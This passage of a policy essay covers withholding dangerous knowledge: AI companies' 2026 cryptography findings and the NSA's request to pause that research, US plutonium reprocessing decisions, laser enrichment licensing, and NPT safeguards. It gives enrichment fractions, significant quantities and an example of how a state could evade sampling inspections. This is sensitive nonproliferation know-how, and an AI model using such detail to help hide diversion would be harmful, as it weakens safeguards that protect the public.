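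Hellman also had regrets, though he still thought most of the work had been right. He admitted that he had pressed ahead because he wanted to make an impact, and had only later considered that the result could have been as harmful as nuclear weapons. Discoverers have a personal stake in publishing and intelligence agencies have one in secrecy, so neither is a neutral judge of the public interest.

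### The weaknesses found by AI in 2026

Quantum computers use quantum physics to solve certain problems far faster than ordinary computers, and a large enough one could break much of today's encryption. Nobody has built one that large, but the United States has already adopted "post-quantum" encryption standards, which rest on different mathematics, and is slowly putting them into use.

As quantum computers improved, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson predicted in *More on whether useful quantum computing is “imminent”* that researchers would stop publishing detailed estimates of the machine needed for codebreaking, much as two physicists in Britain had kept their 1940 estimate of the uranium needed for a bomb within military channels. Google partly followed this course at the end of March 2026. It announced a more efficient way for a quantum computer to break a common type of encryption,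 and published a mathematical proof that the method exists without revealing the method.

In *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, Aaronson reports that cryptographers he respects rejected the comparison with fission and said that decades of experience had taught their field to publish. Aaronson also doubted that Google's approach would help for long, because rivals who know that a better method exists may soon find it. A reader recalled that in 2017 someone announced an attack but withheld the details, and another person reconstructed it within a week.

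Later in 2026, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI faced a more urgent version of this choice. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on December 5, they said that each company, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered mathematical flaws in certain cryptographic methods that internet users rely on. The flaws do not extend to the post-quantum standards.

The companies promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings, are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and did not name the affected algorithms. They are adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks, a narrower measure than withholding a whole model.

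Three days earlier, the NSA and two other agencies had said that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". In a separate notice the same day, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the accompanying guidance tells operators to find and remove several methods that the government does not approve. The guidance does not say that anyone has broken these methods, and it suggests larger versions of established ones as a stopgap.

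Eight large technology companies endorsed the move the same day. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, urged people not to underestimate the warning but said he could not yet give them all the details, according to La Nación's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*. Most organisations therefore had to decide how urgently to act without seeing the evidence.

On December 3, Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the discovery was new and valid (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. About 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, and ordinary users will receive the rest through automatic updates.

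Some of the public alarm concerned a different finding. On November 30 Anthropic had published papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind the main post-quantum standards. One describes a theoretical quantum attack that does not threaten keys of the size people use. Anthropic had first shown drafts to the government and to outside cryptographers. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, thezvi quotes the mathematician Elliot Glazer, who complained that weeks of secrecy over a harmless result had caused unnecessary panic. The complaint is fair for the lattice papers, but the companies were also withholding something more serious, as rumoured.

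### The request to suspend research

The New York Times reported on December 3 that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research. A small team in close contact with the agency was to do any further work, according to Faisal (2026), *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*.

Accounts published on December 6 disagree about the response. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) dates the private talks to the summer and says it is unclear whether every company paused. Officials feared that China might steal the work. The Block's *NSA weighs restrictions on AI-powered cryptography research* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all paused. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) treats the joint statement as a sign that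 testing continues. The statement defends such research but does not clearly say that it is continuing.

Reuters also reported that the NSA is considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies and let the agency see important findings first. Unlike Inman's review, the rules could become compulsory, though Reuters could not establish whether they would or who would enforce them.

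The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner at MIT, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that people can trust encryption only because others have tried hard to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument does not depend on that. If American companies stop looking for weaknesses, a foreign government may find the next one first, and defenders will receive no warning.

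The argument is weaker against a short pause. A pause gives adversaries less to steal, though it does not stop them from looking, and even a few months' delay is useful while organisations replace their encryption. A long pause is harder to justify because its benefit shrinks as other countries' models catch up.

Secrecy has also forced outsiders to take the companies at their word. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected that its security now depends on trusting AI companies and informal "whisper networks" not to hide attacks. Bitcoin's price fell by more than 20% in a week, although rumours probably caused part of the fall.

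### When withholding helps

A simple model shows what these cases have in common. Suppose that an attacker rediscovers, steals or receives a withheld weakness at an average rate of *r* times a year, and that defenders need *T* years to replace the weak system. The expected time during which attackers know the weakness and the system is still in use is:

*T − (1 − e⁻ʳᵀ)/r*

If the discoverer publishes instead, attackers learn of the weakness immediately, but defenders may hurry to replace the affected system. In the table, publication is assumed to reduce the replacement time to two years, or to 0.05 years where a fix is easy to install. All the numbers are illustrative.

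| Situation | *r* | *T* if withheld | Years exposed if withheld | Years exposed if published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few discoverers, and a general warning is enough | 0.1 | 4 | 0.7 | 2 |
| Many discoverers, or a likely leak | 1 | 4 | 3.0 | 2 |
| Few discoverers, but defenders wait for details | 0.1 | 10 | 3.7 | 2 |
| Few discoverers and a quick fix | 0.1 | 0.1 | Less than 0.001 | 0.05 |

Withholding helps most when few groups can make the discovery and none of them publishes early. In early 1939 just two groups were doing the crucial experiment, but one of them, Joliot's, published its results. Withholding also helps more when the remedy takes a long time to install. In the example, secrecy prevents less than three weeks of exposure if the fix is quick, which is seldom worth a long silence. Defenders must also be able to act without the details. Otherwise, secrecy delays them more than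 it delays the attackers.

The model does not fit the 1940 case exactly, because there was no remedy to install against an atomic bomb. Secrecy could only delay the bomb's development, but delay was valuable because the war would end. In the NSA's dispute with Hellman, the finding to be withheld was itself the remedy, so suppressing it would have left the public exposed for longer.

The 2026 findings meet the last two conditions well. Replacing encryption takes years, and an executive order from June 2026 gives American agencies until 2030 or 2031 to move their most valuable systems, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026). Defenders can also install the new standards without knowing how the attack works. But the replacement cannot protect messages that adversaries have already recorded and will decrypt once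 they learn how.

The number of discoverers is less reassuring. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, and others may follow as their models improve. They can also learn roughly where to look from the official advice. If *r* is close to 1, an organisation that takes four years to switch can expect three years of exposure, while one that switches in six months can expect about six weeks. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching in the first half of 2027, years before the government's deadlines.

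## Plutonium recycling and laser enrichment of uranium

Governments have sometimes considered holding back a whole civilian industry, rather than just a finding, because other countries might use its methods to make weapons. The United States has faced this choice with two ways of making reactor fuel. In the 1970s it stopped supporting the recycling of plutonium from used fuel. In November 2026 it licensed what would be the world's first commercial plant for enriching uranium with lasers.

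### Why fuel plants can serve weapons programmes

Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction in most reactors. Enrichment raises that share to between 3% and 5% for ordinary reactor fuel, and to 90% or more for weapons. The same technology can do both, and most of the separation needed for weapons is already done by the time uranium reaches 5%. Starting with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven of them uranium-235, a perfectly efficient plant would have to remove about 860 of the other atoms to reach 5%, but only about 130 more to reach 90%.

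In a reactor, some of the uranium in the fuel turns into plutonium. A reprocessing plant dissolves the used fuel and separates the plutonium, which can then go into new fuel or a bomb. Before separation, the intense radiation from the rest of the fuel makes the plutonium very hard to steal or use.

International inspectors can check whether a declared plant is diverting material, but they cannot stop an employee from taking the design elsewhere. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, which Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany had set up to make reactor fuel. Urenco used centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that separate lighter uranium from heavier. Khan took centrifuge designs to Pakistan and copied the machines for its weapons programme. His network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

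The harm came from technology that worked. Urenco's centrifuges supplied its customers with fuel, but Pakistan's bomb endangered people who neither owned Urenco nor bought from it. Liability could have done little for them, because even a court that found Urenco careless could hardly have put a price on a higher risk of nuclear war in South Asia.

### The American decision on reprocessing

In the early years of nuclear power, engineers thought uranium was scarce, so they planned to recycle plutonium, at first in ordinary reactors and later in breeder reactors, which make more plutonium than they consume. The U.S. government encouraged private companies to build reprocessing plants, but the timeline in the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Fuel Reprocessing* (2008) lists mostly failures. A plant at West Valley, New York, ran from 1966 to 1972 and never reopened because it could not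 meet stricter regulations. General Electric abandoned its plant in Illinois in 1972. Allied-General Nuclear Services began building a large plant at Barnwell, South Carolina, in 1970.

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States. India called the test peaceful, but other governments had proof that civilian help could lead to a bomb. At the time, French and West German companies hoped to sell reprocessing or enrichment plants to Pakistan, South Korea, Taiwan and Brazil.

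In September 1976 Scowcroft, Cannon and Lynn, in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs*, gave President Gerald Ford four options.

| Option | At home | Abroad | Main supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep encouraging private reprocessing | Keep resisting its spread, with no major new effort | None |
| 2 | Also help to pay for a commercial-scale demonstration | Tighten export rules and reward countries that cooperate | Commerce Department |
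| 3 | Help to pay for a demonstration, but proceed further only if safety, safeguards and economic benefits are clear | As in option 2, and hold other countries to the same test | State and Defense Departments, energy agencies, most White House advisers |
| 4 | Oppose reprocessing and look for other ways to use spent fuel | Urge every country to do the same | Arms control and environmental agencies |

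Much of the disagreement was about whether American restraint would influence anyone. The memo suggested that it might help with South Korea, Taiwan, Pakistan and Iran, whose governments could no longer complain that the United States was denying them something it used itself. It expressed doubt that even option 4 would dissuade France, West Germany or Britain. It also described reprocessing as useful but not crucial for at least 10 to 20 years, so waiting would do little harm.

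Ford approved option 3. On October 28, five days before he lost the presidential election, Ford (1976) announced in *Statement on Nuclear Policy* that the United States would no longer treat reprocessing as inevitable and that preventing proliferation must take precedence over economic interests. He asked all countries to stop exporting reprocessing and enrichment technology for at least three years. Countries that accepted restraints would get a reliable supply of fuel, so they would have less reason to build their own plants.

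On April 7, 1977, President Jimmy Carter went further, deferring commercial reprocessing indefinitely and refusing Barnwell any federal money or encouragement (Carter, 1977, *Nuclear Power Policy Statement on Decisions Reached Following a Review*). Later that year the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ended most of its licensing proceedings on plutonium recycling.

President Ronald Reagan lifted the ban on October 8, 1981. A week later, Allied, one of Barnwell's owners, told the energy secretary that it was halting the project. It had concluded that reprocessing was commercially impracticable and could not proceed with private funding.

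### Example, pressure and poor economics

Keeny, in *Plutonium Reprocessing Twenty Years Experience (1977-1997)*, argues that events proved Carter right. He had chaired the study group whose report persuaded Carter, so he was defending his own advice. His main evidence is the price of uranium, which had risen to $40 a pound in the mid-1970s but was about $12 by 1997, less than a tenth of the earlier price after inflation. At that price, making fuel from new ore costs less than separating plutonium. On this view, the United States gave up almost nothing and avoided a trade in which companies would ship tons of plutonium every year.

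Rossin, who ran the Energy Department's nuclear energy office in the 1980s, argues in *U. S. Policy on Spent Fuel Reprocessing* that the policy was a damaging failure. He says other countries ignored the American example, and any government wanting a bomb had easier ways to get one. He thinks the United States should have offered to reprocess other countries' fuel, so that fewer of them would want their own plants. Instead, in his view, it lost its technical lead and much of its influence.

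Rossin also plays down the danger of diversion, but some of his own facts weaken his case. He accepts that measurement errors in a large plant could hide many kilograms of plutonium every month, enough for several bombs a year, and would rely on guards and other physical controls to compensate. He also reports that the United States achieved a nuclear explosion with "reactor-grade" plutonium in 1962. An advanced country would prefer better material, as he says, but a desperate government or a terrorist group might accept reactor-grade plutonium.

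Rossin says that most computer studies found recycled fuel cost no more than new fuel, or slightly less. He adds that fuel made up only a quarter of the cost of generating nuclear power, and generation less than half of what customers paid, so even a 10% saving on fuel would have cut an electricity bill by only about 1%. Utilities had other reasons to want reprocessing, such as waste disposal and the hope of breeder reactors. Still, the small saving supports Carter's judgment that the country could put off reprocessing.

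Keeny and Rossin agree that the other leading nuclear countries did not follow the American example. Carter started an international study of alternatives, during which France, West Germany, Japan and Britain refused to give up plutonium fuel. Some European leaders suspected that the United States, with its large reserves of coal, oil and gas, was seeking a commercial advantage. Keeny concedes that Washington moved too quickly and ended up largely isolated.

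France and Britain went on reprocessing despite cheap uranium, partly for foreign customers such as Japan, which also pursued its own programme. Keeny attributes this to state subsidies, institutional inertia and, in Japan, a deep desire for energy independence. Britain closed its last reprocessing plant only in 2022, and France still reprocesses. Poor economics therefore ended reprocessing that private investors had to fund, but was a much less reliable check on government-funded programmes.

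In the United States, investors had begun to withdraw before any president objected to plutonium recycling, and they did not come back when Reagan invited them. Rossin argues that three years of political uncertainty drove them away. That uncertainty may have hastened the end at Barnwell, but it can't explain why General Electric gave up in 1972. Carter's most important decision was probably to withhold subsidies. Ford's option 3 included a demonstration programme that would have cost more than $1 billion by 1985, and that money might have allowed Barnwell to open.

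South Korea and Taiwan abandoned their reprocessing plans before the United States first restricted reprocessing at home, so they can't have been following an American example. Ford welcomed their decisions in the same October 1976 statement in which he announced the domestic restrictions. They more likely gave in to American pressure, since both depended on the United States for nuclear supplies and military protection. In 1978 Congress strengthened this kind of pressure by requiring American consent to reprocess fuel that the United States had exported.

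Pressure also had limits. In 1978 France dropped its contract to build a reprocessing plant in Pakistan, but Pakistan made its first bombs from uranium that it enriched in Khan's centrifuges. Ford had also asked for restraint on enrichment exports, but by then Khan had been gone from the Netherlands for almost a year. This supports Rossin's argument that blocking one route leaves others open. Blocking a route can still be useful, because a government that has to start again on another loses time and money.

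### Reprocessing policy and surplus plutonium since 1981

Later presidents have changed policy several times. In 1993 the Clinton administration said that the United States did not encourage the civil use of plutonium. Under George W. Bush, the Energy Department proposed a new generation of recycling plants that would be harder to misuse, but never built them. No commercial reprocessing plant has operated in the country since West Valley stopped in 1972.

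President Trump moved policy back towards recycling in May 2025. In Executive Order 14302, he told the Energy Department to review its policies on commercial reprocessing. He also told it to stop most of its programme for diluting and burying surplus plutonium from the weapons programme, and to offer the material to companies as fuel for advanced reactors.

Using surplus plutonium creates less new danger than reprocessing does, because the plutonium already exists in separated form. Keeny made this point about a similar plan in the 1990s, and added that once plutonium has been through a reactor, it is no easier to recover than the plutonium in ordinary spent fuel. But companies would first have to transport the material, store it and make it into fuel, which would give thieves more opportunities than a government vault does. If thieves turned a small reactor company's plutonium into a bomb,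 the company could pay for only a tiny part of the harm.

The plan may also need subsidies. Keeny found that even free plutonium could not compete with enriched uranium in ordinary reactors. Plutonium may compare better in advanced reactors, many of which need a more highly enriched fuel that is still scarce.

### The petition on laser enrichment

In laser enrichment, lasers tuned to a particular wavelength act on the uranium-235 in a gas so that other equipment can separate it. The Australian company Silex Systems invented the version now planned for Kentucky. The United States allowed the technology into the country under an agreement with Australia, and the Energy Department classified it in 2001, according to Grid's *Russia’s war in Ukraine is boosting laser enrichment of uranium* (2022). Global Laser Enrichment (GLE) then applied to build a plant in Wilmington, North Carolina.

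In November 2010 the American Physical Society (APS), the country's main association of physicists, petitioned the NRC to change its rules. Every applicant for an enrichment or reprocessing licence would have to assess the proliferation risks of building and operating the plant. The petition did not ask the NRC to refuse any licence. It wanted applicants to answer questions such as these:

- Could someone easily alter the design to divert nuclear material?
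- Could someone build and run such a plant without being detected?
- Does the technology need unusual parts whose purchase would give a secret plant away?

Francis Slakey, who filed the petition, said that the laser process was up to 16 times as efficient as centrifuges at separating uranium, so plants could be smaller and easier to hide. Physics Today's *APS questions new uranium enrichment technology* (2012) reports that he weighed this danger against a saving of at most $1.85 a month on a consumer's electricity bill, even if lasers captured the whole American market. As with many dangerous technologies, the benefit is small for each person but adds up, here to as much as $2.8 billion a year across about 125 million households.

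The NRC received 2,389 responses, most of them identical emails supporting the petition. It rejected the petition in May 2013 and gave its reasons in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Proliferation Assessment in Licensing Process for Enrichment or Reprocessing Facilities* (2013):

- A company lacks the intelligence needed to judge proliferation risks, while the State Department, the Energy Department and other agencies have it.
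- The government had already assessed the Silex process before letting it into the country.
- Existing rules require plants to protect classified designs, account for their uranium and obey export controls.
- The NRC knew of no enrichment technology too small to detect. GLE's main building in Wilmington would cover about 600,000 square feet, and the plant would use about as much energy as one with centrifuges.
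- The NRC does not consider whether a licence would show other countries that a technology works.

### Who can judge the risk

Government knows more than the applicant about only some of what determines proliferation risk. Intelligence agencies know which governments are looking for enrichment technology, but the applicant knows which parts were hardest to make and how someone might rearrange the equipment. Knowledge is divided in a similar way when officials approve AI models before release. For accidents, the NRC already combines the two kinds of knowledge by having applicants analyse the hazards and its staff check the results. APS had suggested much the same arrangement for proliferation, with other agencies helping the NRC's staff.

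But the NRC would have been right to distrust an applicant's conclusions. GE Hitachi, then the main company behind the project, had commissioned an outside review, which APS cited as evidence that an assessment need not be slow or expensive. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out that three of the review's seven pages were biographies of the reviewers. The review found no greater risk than from a centrifuge plant, and the company did not publish it.

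This is a reason for the government to do the assessment itself, and it had not done one that answered the petition. The assessment it made before the technology arrived from Australia was from 1999, eight years before GLE existed. It dealt with an agreement between two countries, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stated that such assessments do not address domestic licensing. The law does not require even this kind of assessment for a technology developed entirely in the United States. The inventor must report the technology to the Energy Department or apply for a patent, and the department can classify it.

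The argument about size is even weaker, because a government that wants a few bombs needs much less capacity than a commercial plant that supplies many reactors. Acton noted that Khan's plant, with 3,000 centrifuges, was less than a hundredth the size of a modern commercial one.

The demonstration effect is harder to judge. A commercial success would show other governments that laser enrichment is worth pursuing, much as proof that a codebreaking method exists can encourage others to look for it. The physicist Ryan Snyder told Grid that knowledge of the process would inevitably leak if development continued. But he also said that the principle was already public, and that GLE's plans were therefore more a sign of the problem than its cause. If Snyder is right, refusing a licence would only delay the technology, and its owners might take it to another country. The NRC does not consider that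 possibility either, although it is one of the best arguments for granting a licence.

More broadly, the NRC holds that the president and Congress should decide whether to hold back a technology. It gave reprocessing as an example, though it credited Carter with a decision in 1976, when Ford was president. This division of labour makes sense because an independent licensing agency has no mandate to run foreign policy. But it protects outsiders only if somebody in the White House or Congress takes up the question, and it took an Indian nuclear test to draw their attention to reprocessing.

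The commissioners did, however, tell staff to check periodically whether the rules were strong enough for technologies the NRC had never licensed (Bavol, 2013, *Staff Requirements*). Chairman Allison Macfarlane called the existing system robust but wanted a more comprehensive strategy for assessing proliferation risks, according to the Arms Control Association's *NRC Nixes Bid for Proliferation Reviews*.

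### The Paducah licence

GLE received its licence for Wilmington in September 2012 but had not started construction by early 2014, when it turned to Paducah, Kentucky (International Panel on Fissile Materials, *GLE will apply for license to build laser enrichment facility in Paducah*, 2014). A closed government enrichment plant there had left a large stock of depleted uranium, which is uranium with much of its uranium-235 already removed. Demand for enrichment weakened after Fukushima but recovered after Russia, a major supplier, invaded Ukraine in 2022.

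The NRC issued a licence for the Paducah plant on November 30, 2026. Fakti's *US approves first laser uranium enrichment plant* reports that GLE may restore up to 2,000 metric tons of depleted uranium a year to the natural level of uranium-235. GLE may also enrich natural uranium to at most 8% uranium-235, with a capacity of 6 million separative work units a year. A separative work unit measures the effort of enrichment. A large reactor needs roughly 100,000 a year, so the plant could supply about 60 reactors.

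Although the 8% limit is far below weapons grade, a plant that reaches 8% has already removed about 92% of the atoms it must remove to reach 90%, by the idealised count above. Enforcing the limit therefore depends on equipment controls and inspections to make sure that GLE does not enrich further.

GLE has a licence for the plant but has yet to make a final investment decision on the $1.76 billion project. It hopes to begin production by 2030. WKMS's *Global Laser Enrichment granted license for first-of-its-kind uranium facility in Paducah* reports that the company has started clearing the site and could receive nearly $100 million in state and county incentives.

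Opponents had tried to get the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to consider proliferation. Herrick (2025), in *Comments of Will Herrick On Behalf of Kentucky Resources Council On GLE-PLEF-EIS*, warned that laser plants would be easy to hide and reminded the NRC of Khan's theft. The NRC's draft *Environmental Impact Statement for the Global Laser Enrichment, LLC License Application* (2026), issued in March, excluded nonproliferation and international inspections from its scope. The staff would not consider comments on proliferation any further.

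Yet the same draft listed national energy security among the purposes of licensing the plant. Years earlier, a commenter on the APS petition had accused the NRC of a double standard for discussing national security when it favoured a licence and ruling it out of scope when it did not. The accusation fits the 2026 draft well. The final statement in October recommended approval after considering effects on streams, traffic, the local economy, the Indiana bat and the cotton mouse, according to WKMS's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff recommend license for Global Laser Enrichment’s Paducah site* (2026).

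The NRC can reasonably argue that an environmental statement is an awkward place to judge foreign weapons programmes, particularly when much of the evidence is secret. Its security rules still apply, so GLE must screen its staff, guard classified designs and account for its uranium. These rules make it harder for someone to repeat Khan's theft, but GLE will have to prevent leaks throughout a licence that can run for 40 years.

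But no security rule can stop a foreign government from seeing the plant succeed and developing its own version. GLE pays nothing for that risk. Other governments already learned something in October 2025, when GLE announced that it had completed a large-scale demonstration in North Carolina. They will learn much more if the Paducah plant is profitable, so the president and Congress have until about 2030 to ask for the assessment that the NRC declined to require.

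## The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspections

Most of the world relies on the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) to keep other countries from using fuel plants for weapons programmes. The treaty allows countries to run their own reactors and fuel plants, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check that they are not making bombs. The treaty is the core of the nonproliferation regime, the set of treaties, inspections, export rules and sanctions that limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Governments agreed to it two decades after they had failed to agree on a much more ambitious plan.

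### The plan for international ownership

In March 1946 a group of consultants led by J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote a plan for the U.S. State Department, known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report. They did not think inspection would be enough, because if governments could own uranium mines and enrichment plants, inspectors would have to work out what each government meant to do with them. They proposed a United Nations authority that would own all uranium and run every dangerous operation itself. Any national enrichment plant would then break the rules, whatever its purpose.

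Countries could still run power reactors under licence, using fuel that the authority had "denatured" to make it unusable in a bomb. The belief that fuel could be denatured was mistaken, because no such treatment exists. The authority would also spread its plants over several countries, so that no single government would end up with all of them if the arrangement collapsed.

Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American proposal to the United Nations that June, made it much tougher on the Soviet Union. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), which studies the episode for its implications for AI, lists the main changes. Violators would face swift punishment that the permanent members of the UN Security Council could not veto. Private companies would keep the mining and refining. The Soviet Union would have to allow a survey of its uranium before the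 United States gave up anything. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, objected that the Soviets had only two cards to play, American ignorance of their uranium and of their scientific progress, and that Baruch was asking them to give up both at the start.

The Soviet counterproposal reversed the order of the sacrifices. All countries would destroy their atomic bombs within three months, though only the United States had any, and each country would punish violators under its own laws. In December 1946 ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

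Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have opened the Soviet Union to foreigners in a way Stalin considered dangerous, and he had already committed himself to building a bomb. American support was also weak, because many officials expected their monopoly to last for years. Two senior government science advisers had warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States did.

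### What each side gave up

Britain, France and China had all tested nuclear bombs by the end of 1964. China's test surprised both superpowers and led them to work together on a treaty, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. The treaty took effect in 1970, and more than 190 countries have joined it. Under the treaty, only countries that had exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967 count as nuclear states. These are the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China.

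| | The five nuclear states | All other members |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | May keep theirs, but must not help others to get them | Must not make or acquire any |
| Inspection | Voluntary | Compulsory for all nuclear material in peaceful use |
| What they were promised | No new nuclear-armed rivals | Help with peaceful nuclear technology, and negotiations in good faith on disarmament |

Countries without nuclear weapons also gain from one another's promises not to build them. A government that builds a bomb may feel safer, but its neighbours face a new danger, and if one of them builds a bomb in response, the first government may end up worse off. Most countries would prefer a region where nobody has the bomb to one where everybody does. They need to know whether their neighbours are keeping their promises, and inspections help them find out.

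The treaty's exchange of promises is lopsided because inspectors can measure how well a non-nuclear country keeps its promise, but the promise to negotiate on disarmament has no deadline and nobody checks whether it is kept. The treaty also lets any member leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. A member may take uranium out of inspection to fuel a naval reactor if it tells the IAEA and agrees on the arrangements with the agency.

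### How the inspections work

Safeguards are the accounting and inspections the IAEA uses to check that nobody is diverting nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA's *Safeguards explained* describes a yearly process in which the agency evaluates what it knows about a country, decides what to check there, carries out the checks and draws a conclusion.

The process starts with the country's own declaration of how much nuclear material it has, where that material is, and how each plant is laid out. Under the original rules, a government normally had to hand over the design of a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. It must now do so as soon as it decides to build.

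Inspectors then compare a plant's books with what the government reported and with what they find on site, a procedure that the IAEA likens to auditing a bank. They count and weigh items, measure radiation and send small samples to laboratories. For a plant that handles powders or liquids, they calculate the material unaccounted for:

*opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

The difference between the nuclear material a plant has on record and the amount measured is almost never exactly zero, because every measurement has some error. Suppose a reprocessing plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and its operators can measure the flow to within 1%. The uncertainty is then 80 kilograms, so accounting alone can't rule out theft from a plant that large.

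Nuclear material is easier to account for when it is stored in separate containers. Inspectors rarely have time to measure every container, so they choose some at random. Suppose a store holds 100 cans with 1 kilogram of plutonium in each, and the government has secretly emptied eight of them. If inspectors measure 25 cans, the chance that they miss all eight is roughly *(1 − 25/100)⁸*, or 10%. The government could instead take the same 8 kilograms by removing 80 grams from every can. Inspectors would then be certain to pick an altered can, but they would need an instrument precise enough to detect an 8% loss.

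Between visits, the International Atomic Energy Agency relies on tamper-indicating seals, cameras, and detectors, some of which send data directly to its headquarters in Vienna. Inspectors call this "continuity of knowledge". If they have sealed a vault and filmed its door, they do not have to measure everything inside again. They also take wipe samples from surfaces, because a few particles of highly enriched uranium can show that a plant has made material its owner did not declare.

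The IAEA has a core group of about 275 inspectors, who together spend more than 14,000 days a year in the field. In 2024 they checked over 1,300 sites, so the average site got about 11 inspector-days.

### Significant quantities and detection times

The agency decides how often to visit by considering how much material would matter and how quickly a government could use it. A "significant quantity" is the approximate amount of material from which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be excluded. The table gives values from the IAEA's safeguards glossary.

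| Material | Significant quantity | Time to turn it into metal bomb parts |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days if already metal, 1–3 weeks if a compound |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | The same |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

Estimates of how long a government would need to turn nuclear material into a bomb assume that it already has the workshops and has built and tested the rest of the weapon. The International Atomic Energy Agency's standard practice has been to check separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium about once a month, used fuel every three months and low-enriched uranium once a year. The aim is to detect a theft before the material can be made into a bomb, so that other governments have time to respond.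 Monthly checks are too slow for plutonium or highly enriched uranium in metal form, which could be made into a bomb in ten days.

The thresholds may also be too high. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the U.S. Energy Department uses a figure of 4 kilograms. A paper from the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center repeats a proposal to reduce the thresholds for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight. According to Moore, the agency hasn't changed them because halving the plutonium threshold would require about twice as many inspections, and members disagree about paying for the ones they have. The 8-kilogram threshold for plutonium is partly a budget decision, and the public should not take it as the minimum needed for a bomb.

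### Iraq's hidden programme and the Additional Protocol

For two decades inspectors concentrated on the sites and materials that governments declared. Iraq was a member in good standing, and inspectors who visited its declared sites found no serious problems. After the 1991 Gulf War, investigators discovered a large secret programme with a complete weapon design. According to CSIS, experts later concluded that Iraq might have been less than a year from its first test.

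The inspectors had confirmed that Iraq's declaration was correct but had not established that it was complete. In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Model Additional Protocol to help it check for completeness. A country that accepts it must also report activities such as uranium mining, fuel research and the manufacture of centrifuge parts, and must let inspectors into more places at short notice. If the agency finds no sign of diversion or of anything hidden, it can draw what it calls the broader conclusion, that all of the country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. By June 2026 it had drawn that conclusion for 75 countries and was still evaluating 63 others with the protocol in force, according to the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service.

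The protocol is optional, and countries with something to hide have the most reason to refuse it. Syria had not accepted it when Israel bombed a building there in 2007 that turned out to be an undeclared reactor, which the IAEA had largely missed.

### Enforcement and export rules

The IAEA cannot punish a country that breaks its safeguards agreement. If its 35-member Board of Governors finds a violation, it reports the country to the UN Security Council, which can order sanctions or authorise force. The Council's five permanent members, the same five countries that the treaty allows to keep nuclear weapons, can each veto these measures.

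Baruch wanted to abolish this veto. It matters a great deal for measures short of war. In 2024, for example, Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored UN sanctions on North Korea. Baruch's critics said the veto hardly mattered, because only the threat of war could stop a government that broke a nuclear agreement, whatever the voting rules. They may have been right about the most determined violators.

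Export controls supplement the inspections. India's 1974 test, which used civilian supplies from abroad, prompted the main exporting countries to form the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its members, now 48 governments, agree to withhold reactors, fuel and fuel-making equipment from countries that refuse inspection. After the discoveries in Iraq, the group began to require inspection of everything nuclear in the buyer's country and added a list of dual-use goods such as precision machine tools. These goods are chokepoints, scarce inputs that few suppliers control. Restricting their sale makes a secret programme slower and easier to notice, though Abdul Qadeer Khan's network evaded the rules by ordering parts from workshops in several countries.

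The Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules aren't legally binding, and its members sometimes put other interests first. In 2008 they exempted India at the urging of the United States, although India had never joined the treaty and had tested nuclear bombs again in 1998. India therefore got much of the civilian nuclear trade that other countries had given up nuclear weapons to obtain.

### Whether the treaty has limited proliferation

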